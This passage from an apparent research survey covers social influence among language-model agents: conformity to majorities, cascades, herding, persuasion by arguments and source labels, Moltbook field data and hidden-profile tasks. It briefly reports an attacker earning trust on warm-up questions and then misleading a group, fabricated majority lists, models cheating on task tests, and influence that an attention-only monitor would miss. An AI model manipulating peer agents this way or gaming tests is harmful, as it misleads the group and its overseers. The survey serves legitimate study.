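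A temporary stubborn minority can cause a permanent change in such a group. In the belief layer of Akbar and colleagues, opinion rose smoothly with the share of immovable agents, but here it jumps. With β = 1.5 and no bias, the formula predicts that five stubborn agents are enough to overturn a settled majority among 50 ordinary ones. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards the existing majority, it takes about 20. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification to 50 ordinary agents and later removed them. The ordinary agents had no memory of earlier steps, but they kept the new position because each still saw a list on which most of the others held it. When the topic was energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The majority doesn't have to be real, because an agent responds to whatever list it sees, including a fabricated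 one.

The paper describes agents as adopting positions they would reject in isolation. But the researchers estimated h from choices agents made after seeing their peers' positions, so confirming this would require a separate test without peers. "Misaligned" in the paper's title means contrary to the group's own tendency, not necessarily to human values. Changing the wording of the prompt also shifted β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

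### Whether larger groups conform more

The two studies found conflicting effects of group size. In the experiment with letters, β fell as the group grew. In the experiment with real positions, which used three models in groups of 20 to 500, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew, while the bias shrank. The first result implies that large groups are harder to unite, while the second implies that they are easier to trap in a position their members disfavour.

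The studies used different models, options and prompts, and neither shows which difference is responsible. Newer models may read a list of hundreds of entries more reliably. This would fit the first study's finding that more capable models could coordinate in larger groups.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a third pattern in a game where the list doesn't get longer as the group grows. Agents meet in random pairs, each names one of two words, and both score points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. The researchers measured how four models respond to every possible memory, then used these responses to simulate groups of many sizes.

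Larger groups became more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White" required about 10,000. In small groups, an early lead gained by luck often decides the outcome. In large groups, luck averages out and the agents' systematic tendencies determine the outcome, though it may still go against their initial preference. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

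### Information cascades

In these experiments, agents could choose repeatedly. If each agent decides only once, in sequence, the first few choices have far more influence. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, which economists introduced in 1992. Each agent receives a private signal that is right with probability q. It sees the choices of all earlier agents but not their signals, and picks the option that is more likely to be right. If both options are equally likely, it follows its own signal.

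Let b be the probability that option A is right, given the earlier choices. An agent follows its own signal as long as b is between 1 − q and q. Outside that range, the signal is too weak to change the agent's choice, so the choice reveals nothing about the signal. The next agent then faces the same b, so it also ignores its own signal and makes the same choice, as does every agent after it. This is called an information cascade.

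Suppose renewing the lease is right, signals are right 70% of the time, and the agents start with no view, so b = 0.5.

- The first agent gets a wrong signal and chooses to move. The probability that renewing is right, judging by this choice, falls to 0.30.
- The second also gets a wrong signal and chooses to move. The probability falls to 0.16.
- The third gets a right signal, which raises its own estimate only to 0.30, so it also chooses to move.

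The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, so it is in the same position, as is every later agent. The first two signals are both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which locks in the wrong answer, and both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which locks in the right one. If the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel out and the third decides as if it were the first. In a long sequence, the group therefore locks in the wrong answer with a probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%.

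Agents late in the sequence benefit from following, since they are right 84.5% of the time instead of 70%. But the group loses all the information in their signals. The sequence's majority is right about 84.5% of the time however long the sequence is, while a plain vote among seven independent agents is right 87.4% of the time. A plain vote among a thousand would almost never be wrong, as the jury theorem implies.

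A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little evidence. If a later agent has a signal that is right 90% of the time, and the others know this, it follows that signal even against the cascade. If the signal favours renewing, the agent chooses to renew, b rises to 0.62, and the next agent goes back to using its own signal.

### Herding among language-model agents

Language models don't necessarily weigh evidence as this model assumes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested 13 of them in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), using a version of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training. Each agent received a persona with favourite music genres, saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

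For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the other agents. In another 16 separate populations of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these populations saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first. All 16 started with no recommendations, so any differences between populations under the same conditions came from chance and from how agents responded to earlier choices.

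If agents mostly judge for themselves, a song's popularity in these populations should match its popularity among the independent agents. If they herd, its popularity should depend on what the first few agents recommended. The table shows how strongly songs' popularity correlated with each of these, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The columns for the first 30 agents compare their recommendations with those of all later agents.

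| Population | Random order: independent popularity | Random order: first 30 agents | Popular songs first: independent popularity | Popular songs first: first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
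| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

When popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents were a better predictor of later popularity than independent judgement for all 13 models. For Gemma 3 4B, these early choices almost completely determined the result. A song that few agents pick also has little chance to recover, because an agent can recommend only the four songs whose lyrics it has read.

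In the Music Lab experiments, populations of people usually corrected themselves. Downloads moved closer to the songs' independent popularity between the first and second halves of the experiments in 15 of 16 populations. When songs were shown in no particular order, the correlation between the rankings by downloads and by independent popularity rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among language-model agents, some populations moved closer to independent popularity and others moved away from it, and when popular songs were shown first, the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that agent populations might still correct themselves over longer sequences.

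The agents' recommendations also differed more from independent judgement than people's downloads did. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the agents' average gap was about nine times the human one when songs appeared in random order and four times when popular songs came first. But people heard the music, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them, so the researchers treat the human figures as a rough benchmark. When they let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but the main patterns remained.

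More capable models herded less in this experiment, and reasoning models herded less than the others. In the experiments on majority force, by contrast, more capable models followed the majority more closely. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Agents choosing between two letters can use only the others' choices, so a capable model that reads the list accurately will follow the majority. Agents choosing songs can also weigh the lyrics and a persona's tastes. The study of real positions also turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum.

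### When the majority is worth following

Following the majority is sound when its members judged independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose an agent's own evidence favours moving, while three of its four peers favour renewing and one favours moving. If all five judged independently and are each right 70% of the time, the agent should switch to renewing. Its own view and that of the peer who agrees with it cancel out two of the three votes for renewing, and the remaining vote makes renewing 70% likely to be right.

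If two of the three had copied the third, the same list would contain only one independent judgement for renewing. The peer that favours moving would cancel it out, leaving only the agent's own evidence, which gives moving a 70% probability of being right. Treating the copies as separate evidence would count one judgement three times. In a cascade, an extreme case of this copying, a hundred agents may agree on the basis of two signals.

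Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even when they answer separately, as they did in experiments by Hao and colleagues. An agent running on the same model as its peers should therefore give their agreement much less weight than it would give independent judgements.

Making agents more resistant to majorities in general also makes them ignore majorities that are right. Hashemi and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models in which measures against conformity generally involved this trade-off. Prompting the models to reason helped them both resist wrong majorities and accept right ones on questions they could work out, but not on harder science questions or questions of factual recall. A group can avoid much of the trade-off by having every agent record an answer before it sees a count of the others' answers, so that the first count reflects separate judgements rather than copying.

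## What arguments and their sources add

A vote count shows an agent how many peers disagree with it, but not why. An argument gives a reason, and its weight should depend on how much more likely the agent would be to encounter such an argument if the peer's conclusion were right than if it were wrong. A rational agent multiplies its odds on that conclusion by the ratio of these two probabilities.

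Suppose an agent is choosing between renewing a warehouse lease and moving, and is 70% sure that renewing is better. Its odds in favour of moving are then 3 to 7. A peer argues that moving would save more in rent than it would add in delivery costs. If the peer is three times as likely to make an argument this strong when moving is better as when renewing is better, the odds triple to 9 to 7, and the probability that moving is better rises from 30% to 56%. If the peer could write an equally good case for either side, the argument should leave the odds at 3 to 7. Language models can often do this, since they will argue for whatever position a prompt assigns them.

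The same rule applies to the source of a message. If a peer is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and errs independently of the listener, its answer without any argument should multiply the listener's odds on that answer by 4. If the peer is right only half the time, its answer should have no effect. A professional title should count only as far as it predicts accuracy.

### Reasons and bare answers

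Batra and colleagues ran debates on 2,400 questions to find out which parts of a message change a listener's answer. The questions are split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, which includes harmful requests that a model should refuse. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. On the other 700, a change of answer measures influence but not whether the answer improved. Each debate ran for three rounds among three copies of one open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B).

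The researchers took first-round cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the listener, and edited what the listener read. The listener saw the peers' full messages, only their final answers, only their reasoning with the final-answer line removed, or nothing from them. The researchers compared the probability the listener gave to the peer's answer with the probability it gave to its own earlier answer.

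On Qwen, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. A listener starting at 50% would move to 64% after reading only the answer and to 79% after reading only the reasoning. The full message would move the same listener to 88%. It multiplied the odds by about 7, close to the product of the two separate effects. On a logarithmic scale, where these effects add, reasoning made up 69% of the total on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. On values questions, its share was between 66% and 70% on all three models.

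On Llama, however, the full message had more influence than the two effects added together, and on Gemma it had less. The comparison may also overstate how much the reasons themselves matter. Reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line, and it is much longer than a bare answer, and length alone can make a message more persuasive.

### How early the listener settles

In a second experiment, Batra and colleagues examined when the listener's answer changed. In cases where it had changed, they cut off the listener's written reasoning at several points, including before the first word, and made the model answer immediately. Before writing any reasoning, the listener already gave its eventual new answer in 65% of cases on Qwen, 52% on Llama and 49% on Gemma, compared with 22%, 35% and 13% in the reflection control.

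In roughly half or more of these changes, then, the listener had already made its choice from reading its peers before it wrote its explanation. If an agent says in a transcript that it checked the figures and now agrees, that is therefore weak evidence that checking changed its mind. But the early choice could still change. When the researchers gave Qwen neutral filler text before it answered, the gap between debate and reflection stayed about the same. When they inserted reasoning that the model had written about a different question, the gap fell from 43 points to under 5.

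The timing of a message can also decide whether it has any effect. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on whether a cheating peer leads other agents to cheat. The peer posted its message only after every agent had run the task's tests once. In an exploratory analysis, the message changed the behaviour of models that were still deciding at that point, but not of the three models that cheated most. Agents running on GPT never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed.

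### The name on the message

Batra and colleagues also kept a peer's argument fixed and changed the description of its source. They introduced the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. In a separate test, they swapped the labels on two messages, so the listener saw a peer's text as its own previous answer. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds in favour of the answer in the text.

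| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor track record to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Peer's text labelled as the listener's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A stated track record outweighed professional status on all three models, as it should if the goal is accuracy. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. But the listener had no way to check the record, which was only a phrase in the prompt. Abedini and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this kind of trust by earning a high score on warm-up questions and then misleading the group.

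The listener's preference for text labelled with its own name is harder to justify. The position of the text in the prompt made almost no difference. All three agents were copies of one model, so a listener's earlier text was no more likely to be right than a peer's. The preference makes an agent slower to copy its peers, but it preserves the agent's mistakes as much as its correct answers.

Batra and colleagues also traced how a peer's message affects the answer inside the model. Language models mostly draw on earlier text through attention, a mechanism that links each word to the words before it. When every link to the peers' messages was blocked, the messages no longer influenced Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, about a fifth of the influence remained, because most of that model's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of using attention. A monitor that tracked only attention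 would not detect this remaining influence.

All these measurements come from small open models, one set of English questions and one form of debate, so the sizes of the effects may differ in larger models.

### Whether the speaker or the listener decides

When two agents disagree and one gives way, the speaker may have argued well or the listener may give way easily. Telling these explanations apart requires pairing each speaker with many listeners and each listener with many speakers.

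In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on three labelling tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering yes-or-no common-sense questions, and judging whether a remark was sarcastic. Two models labelled each item separately and explained their choices. If they disagreed, one model (the listener) saw the other's (the speaker's) label and explanation beside its own and chose again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and calculated an influence score, from 0 if the listener never moved towards the speaker's label to 1 if it always switched.

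Most scores were above 0.5, and they varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). These scores compare the listener's second answer with its first, not with a reflection control. But listeners whose peer agreed with them almost never changed their label, so being asked again probably explains little of the change.

Models that judged remarks consistently on their own were not always harder to sway. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 3 27B almost always gave the same label when it judged a remark repeatedly, yet its influence score as a listener was 0.89. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave mixed labels on 58% of the remarks but had the lowest score, 0.28. One likely reason is that consistency on this task often reflected a default answer, which a model can repeat without having any evidence for it. Six of the seven models gave one particular label every time to 73%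 to 98% of the remarks, although the two labels were about equally common in the data.

Model size was also a poor predictor of persuasiveness. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models persuaded the large ones at least as well as the large ones persuaded them, while the small Qwen model was a weak persuader. Arguments could also have the opposite of their intended effect. In 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the listener became more likely to give its original label after reading the opposing case. This effect was strongest in Qwen 2.5 72B.

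In one check by Laustsen and colleagues, removing all explanations on the sarcasm task raised Llama 3.3 70B's influence on Qwen 2.5 72B from 0.13 to 0.53, which seems to contradict the finding that reasoning carries more influence than a bare answer. But this removed Qwen's explanation as well as Llama's, and removing Qwen's whole earlier answer raised the score further, to 0.76. Qwen had apparently been giving extra weight to its own earlier text, much as the models in Batra's experiment did with text under their own name. With Llama as the listener, removing the explanations reduced the score from 0.53 to 0.45.

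The content of the explanations also mattered. The researchers swapped the answers of Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw the other's text as its own. Both gave more weight to the text that gpt-oss-20b had written, regardless of which agent the prompt said had written it.

### A game with money at stake

The listener's role was even larger in a negotiation game. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games among fifteen agents. In each game, a requester tried to persuade a holder with a fictional $100 to give money to a cause. The holder could give if it judged this reasonable, but its prompt made keeping the money the priority. Every agent played every other in both roles.

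Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variance in the share that changed hands, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Replacing the holder could change the average share by up to 84 percentage points, while replacing the requester could change it by up to 25. Particular pairings explained about 3% of the variance. The rest, about half of the total, came from differences between games that neither agent's identity explained.

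Part of this gap came from five extreme agents. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two that the researchers had trained to persuade gave away unusually large amounts. Without these five, the holder explained 22% of the variance and the requester 4%, a ratio of about five to one, which is close to the ratio in the labelling tasks.

Sadab and colleagues also varied what the requesters argued, instructing them to appeal for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in crisis in the other half. The instructions did change the arguments, since requesters named a particular person in 80% of their messages when appealing for one person and in 44% when appealing for a group. But the amounts differed little, at 19.8% of the money for one person and 22.0% for a group.

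The holders differed in how they responded to the opening request, and those that refused more often on the first turn lost less overall (rank correlation −0.73). Holders went on to give everything in 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, and in 95% when it was above $50. Some holders that rarely refused also lost little, because they began with small gifts.

Sadab and colleagues name several limits to these results:

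- They come from one game, in which every holder had an instruction to keep the money. Part of the holder's share of the variance may measure how strictly each model follows that instruction, and a neutral prompt could reduce it.
- The requester could not deceive, call tools, supply evidence or make binding commitments, any of which might give it more influence.
- The confidence intervals treat the fifteen agents as fixed, so the percentages describe this group of agents and not agents in general.
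- The researchers varied the appeal in only one way. More varied or better-optimised arguments might matter more.

The roles also favour the holder, which alone controls the money, while the requester can only try to persuade it. In a committee, by contrast, every agent both argues and votes. Choosing committee members by how well they argue would still be a mistake, because success as a requester barely predicted success as a holder. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, was among the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder.

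### Explicit reasoning on both sides

Some models write out long reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects persuasion, using seven models, three of which could run with or without thinking. A speaker argued for a particular wrong answer to exam questions that the listener had answered correctly.

Explicit reasoning made agents more persuasive and harder to persuade. When the speaker sent its thinking along with its argument, the share of listeners that adopted the wrong answer rose by 21 percentage points on average. When the listener's thinking was switched on, that share fell by 3 points if the speaker withheld its thinking and by 10 points if the speaker sent it. Speakers that withheld their thinking were not reliably more persuasive than speakers that did not think, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was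 about 9 points less persuasive.

Much of the benefit from sending thinking came from the extra length. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues replaced the speaker's thinking with other text:

| What the speaker sent besides its argument | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
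| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the question | 32.4% |

A rational listener would ignore padding, since a peer can add it as easily to a wrong answer as to a right one. The low figure in the last row shows that content still matters, because speakers were less persuasive when they sent thinking that didn't match the argument than when they sent nothing extra. Length may also explain some of the 69% share for reasoning in Batra's comparison, since the bare answer was a single line and the reasoning was a full message.

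In a case study on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues took a message that had persuaded the listening model to change its answer. When they hid the words that stated the speaker's conclusion but left the reasoning in place, the listener kept its original answer. This suggests that the model relied more on the conclusion than on the reasoning.

Like the two studies of speakers and listeners, this one found that the listener's ability mattered more than the speaker's. Models weaker at mathematics were easier to persuade, while stronger speakers persuaded little better than weak ones. Laustsen and colleagues, by contrast, found that size does not predict resistance. The results probably differ because a capable model can hold on to an exam answer it knows, but may have little knowledge to rely on when judging sarcasm. All the exam questions listed the right answer first and the speaker's target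 last. When the researchers swapped the two, the persuasion rates changed but the pattern across models remained.

### Persuasion passed on by others

In a larger group, an argument often reaches an agent through an intermediary. Relaying usually weakens persuasion, because the argument has to persuade the intermediary and then the final agent. If each step succeeds 54% of the time, independently of the other, both succeed 29% of the time. In one chain tested by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B persuaded a Hunyuan-7B agent in 54.2% of cases directly, but in 19.6% when Llama-3-8B had to pass the argument on. On questions of opinion, an intermediary that restated the argument in its own words was occasionally slightly more persuasive than the original speaker. In the clearest example, the rate rose from 63.9% to 65.5%, a gain too small to support a conclusion.

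*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations on five networks of 18 to 42 agents, copied from real Twitter follower networks. Ordinary agents read a short feed, then posted, commented or reposted, and then rated a policy statement, such as one on climate. The researchers converted the rating into a belief between 0 and 1. In half the runs, one persuader argued for the statement throughout, and in the other half, a second persuader argued against it.

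When a supporter and an opponent both tried to persuade them, agents moved towards whichever side they had heard from more. Over ten rounds, direct messages from the supporter were associated with a rise in belief of 0.16 to 0.26, depending on the model, and direct messages from the opponent with a fall of 0.22 to 0.32. When ordinary agents passed on the opponent's case, the associated fall was 0.015 to 0.053. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, a relayed message from the opponent was associated with about as large a shift as a direct one.

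These figures are associations and may not measure the effect of the messages alone. An agent close to a persuader in the network saw more of its posts, but the researchers had also set each agent's starting belief according to that closeness. With one persuader, most agents in the four sparser networks moved towards its position, but the number of messages they saw did not predict how far they moved. With two persuaders, the final beliefs stayed close to the rating each model gave with no feed, which resembles the drift towards a model's own view in groups without persuaders.

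Ordinary agents stated a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and expressed a softer position in 12.4%. Most of the movement in the ratings was therefore not visible in the posts. Similarly, in *Believed but Not Said*, agents privately adopted false answers that did not appear in the transcript.

### Field evidence from Moltbook

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people can only watch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as on human forums. These patterns show what agents pay attention to, but they do not show whether any agent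 changes its position.

On that point, two studies of the site reached opposite conclusions. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no influence. They first checked whether agents wrote more posts like the ones that had earned the most votes, and found no more of a shift than when they shuffled the votes at random. They then compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones. The change in similarity was about the same as for a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

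In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. For 71% of the 9,214 agents with enough data, the later posts were less similar to the agent's description of itself. Hostility also seemed to spread. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts.

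The evidence for the effect of upvotes is weak because the comparison does not separate votes from the passage of time. In Feng and colleagues' own data, agents drifted away from their self-descriptions during their first week in any case. On 9 February, 96% of posts on the site were commands for trading a token, so an agent that joined in would also appear to have drifted. The claim that upvotes led agents to post more holds only for the most popular agents. Many of the others wrote less than half of their posts after their greatest success.

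The finding on hostility is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who measured later posts rather than replies. An agent replying to a hostile comment has that comment in its input, but it may not when it writes a new post the next day. Hostile posts may also be about topics that draw hostile replies from any agent. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), another study of Moltbook, likewise warns that links between replies show association, not cause, and calls for controlled simulations.

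Neither study measured persuasion directly. The similarity scores mostly capture what a post is about, so they could stay the same even if an agent changed sides on a question. The agents also had little conversation in which persuasion could occur. In Feng and colleagues' data, about two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of pairs of agents that interacted commented on each other's posts. The agents had no joint decision to make, so Moltbook is a poor guide to committees whose members must read one another's arguments and vote.

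### Training agents to accept good arguments

An agent has to accept some persuasion to learn from its peers, but if it gives way too easily, it adopts wrong answers. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) was an early attempt to train models both to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones. It compared models trained on a balance of the two with models trained on only one, and tested them all on equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion.

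Training only for resistance helped models reject wrong answers but largely destroyed their ability to accept right ones. Training only for acceptance had the opposite effect. Balanced training for both gave the best overall accuracy. It also helped teams in which Llama 3.1 70B discussed questions with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. These teams did well whichever model spoke first, while the accuracy of teams with one-sided training or none depended on the order.

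Later experiments confirm that training can change a listener greatly, but they mostly train or test only one side of the balance. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the model always played the persuader and almost never refused anything. When it then played the holder, it gave away 84% of its money, up from 12%. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to refuse, using 842 refusals by two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. A requester trained on successful appeals took 99% of the money from the untrained holder and 2% from the trained one.

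The trained holder succeeded by refusing every request, which was the right policy because its orders were to keep the money. The game included no requests that the holder should have accepted, so the result can't show whether it would still recognise one. Refusing everything resembles the fault of the resistance-only models from 2024, but this game's scoring doesn't penalise it.

Instead of training the listener, Zhao and colleagues prompted it to examine a message's logic and evidence and to look for claims that were unsupported or purely rhetorical. Fewer listeners then adopted wrong answers. But on the exam questions, every listener started with the right answer, so any resistance counted as a success. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt can also stop an agent from accepting a useful correction, and they recommend that agents check claims against outside evidence. For example,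 an agent could check an argument about the warehouse's rent by reading the lease.

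## Sharing evidence

Evidence gives the listener a new fact instead of a new reason. A rational agent should weigh it by the same rule as an argument, multiplying its odds on a claim by how many times more likely the fact is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two agents start at even odds on whether a warehouse's roof needs replacing. One reads an inspection report that is twice as likely to turn up if the roof needs replacing as if it doesn't, so its odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. The other finds repair bills that favour replacement 3 to 1, which takes it to 75%. If an error in the report doesn't make an error in the bills more likely, an agent that sees both multiplies the ratios and gets 6 to 1, or 86%.

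Averaging the two positions would give only 71%. In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, no agent can leave the range of the starting positions, so these two agents could never get above 75%. Two agents that lean the same way for different reasons should both become surer than either was at the start, so fixed persuadability is the wrong rule for agents with separate evidence. But agents that drift towards a shared bias also move beyond their starting positions, so rising confidence in a transcript doesn't prove that the agents shared evidence.

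### Agreeing by exchanging probabilities

The two agents might not need to describe their documents. If the first knows that the second also started at even odds and has separate evidence, it can infer from the second's "75%" that this evidence favours replacement 3 to 1. It can then multiply its own odds by 3 and reach 86%.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two rational agents must give a claim the same probability if they have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if neither had seen any evidence, and if their current probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

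The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that, as a matter of common knowledge, contains the real one. The first agent's information divides this set into pieces, and the agent knows which piece contains the real situation. Because its probability for the claim is common knowledge, that probability must be the same in every piece, say 70%. The claim's probability over the whole set is then also 70%. The second agent's information divides the set into different pieces, but the same reasoning shows that its probability also equals the claim's probability over the whole set. The agents share a prior, so this probability is the same for both, and they agree.

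Two agents can know each other's figures and still disagree, as an example of Aumann's shows. There are four equally likely cases, and the claim is true in cases 1 and 4. Agent A can tell only whether the case is among the first two or the last two. Agent B can tell only whether it is case 4. If the real case is 1, A is left with cases 1 and 2 and gives the claim 50%, while B is left with cases 1, 2 and 3 and gives it 33%. Each can work out the other's figure. The theorem doesn't apply because B can't rule out case 3, and in case 3 A would not know whether B's figure was 33% or 100%.

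If they now tell each other their figures, the disagreement ends:

- A says 50%. B learns nothing, because A would say this in all four cases.
- B says 33%. This rules out case 4, which A had ruled out already.
- A says 50% again. In case 3, B's message would have taken A down to 0%, so B can now rule out case 3 as well. B moves to 50%.

A's second message repeats its first word for word, but only the second changes B's mind. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that an exchange like this always ends in agreement if the agents share a prior and each could have made only finitely many different observations. But for any number of steps, there is a case in which both agents keep repeating the same conflicting estimates until the last step, when they agree. So a long disagreement doesn't by itself show that either agent is stubborn.

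Approximate agreement takes less communication. *The Complexity of Agreement*, a later paper on the same question, gives a bound on how much two agents must exchange to come within a margin ε of each other with high probability. The bound is on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each agent knows. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that is on the order of 100 bits.

### Agreement without the pooled answer

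Two agents can agree on a probability and still miss what their combined evidence would show. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with dice. Two agents each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number, which is one sixth whatever either rolled. Both know this before they speak, so they already agree, and exchanging probabilities will never change their estimates. If either named its number, the other would know for certain whether the rolls matched.

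Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the exchange takes one step to reach the same figure as direct pooling. Slightly uneven dice illustrate why. If each number has a different probability, between 16.4% and 17.0% in the review's example, an agent's exact figure reveals its roll.

This escape depends on agents reporting exact figures. An agent that rounded to the nearest percent would reveal much less. Language-model agents that express beliefs in ordinary sentences are even less precise, as the listeners' errors in Akbar and colleagues' belief-layer experiments show.

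A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, an agent with no prior view of a coin's bias sees one toss land heads and gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads. An agent that has seen three heads and a tail gives the same figure. A third party that hears only "67%" can't tell which agent it is dealing with, although the one that has seen four tosses should change its estimate less in response to new evidence. An agent that states its evidence instead of its conclusion avoids both problems, as long as it picks the facts that matter.

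### Hidden profiles

Groups of people are bad at sharing evidence. In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by combining facts that each holds alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the idea into HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language-model agents.

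In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City lies over a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader then has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
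- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- The supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

No single one of these facts rules out an option. The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway. A vote without discussion can't identify it, because every voter is probably wrong in the same way. Discussion can therefore help most on hidden-profile tasks.

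Discussion also easily goes wrong on these tasks, because a fact that every agent holds is more likely to come up than a private fact, which only one agent holds. Suppose each of four agents mentions any given fact it holds with a probability of 30%. A fact that all four hold then comes up 76% of the time, and a private fact 30% of the time. If each agent has one private fact, all four come up in fewer than 1% of discussions. Research on people is consistent with this. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis in which groups spent much more of their discussion on common facts than on unique ones, and found the right answer much less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

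HiddenBench combines three tasks that the researchers designed, five from earlier studies of people and 57 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. They tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. No agent knew that the others held different facts. The table gives the share of agents that chose correctly.

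| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | One agent with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Discussion helped most models, but their average score afterward was still no better than a random guess among three options. The differences between models were large, and general ability didn't predict them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 45 points from discussion, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

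The comparison with people covers only three tasks and 96 participants, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes. On those tasks, people were less accurate than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts but more accurate after group discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between people's starting accuracy and their accuracy with all the facts, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1.

### Why the facts stay hidden

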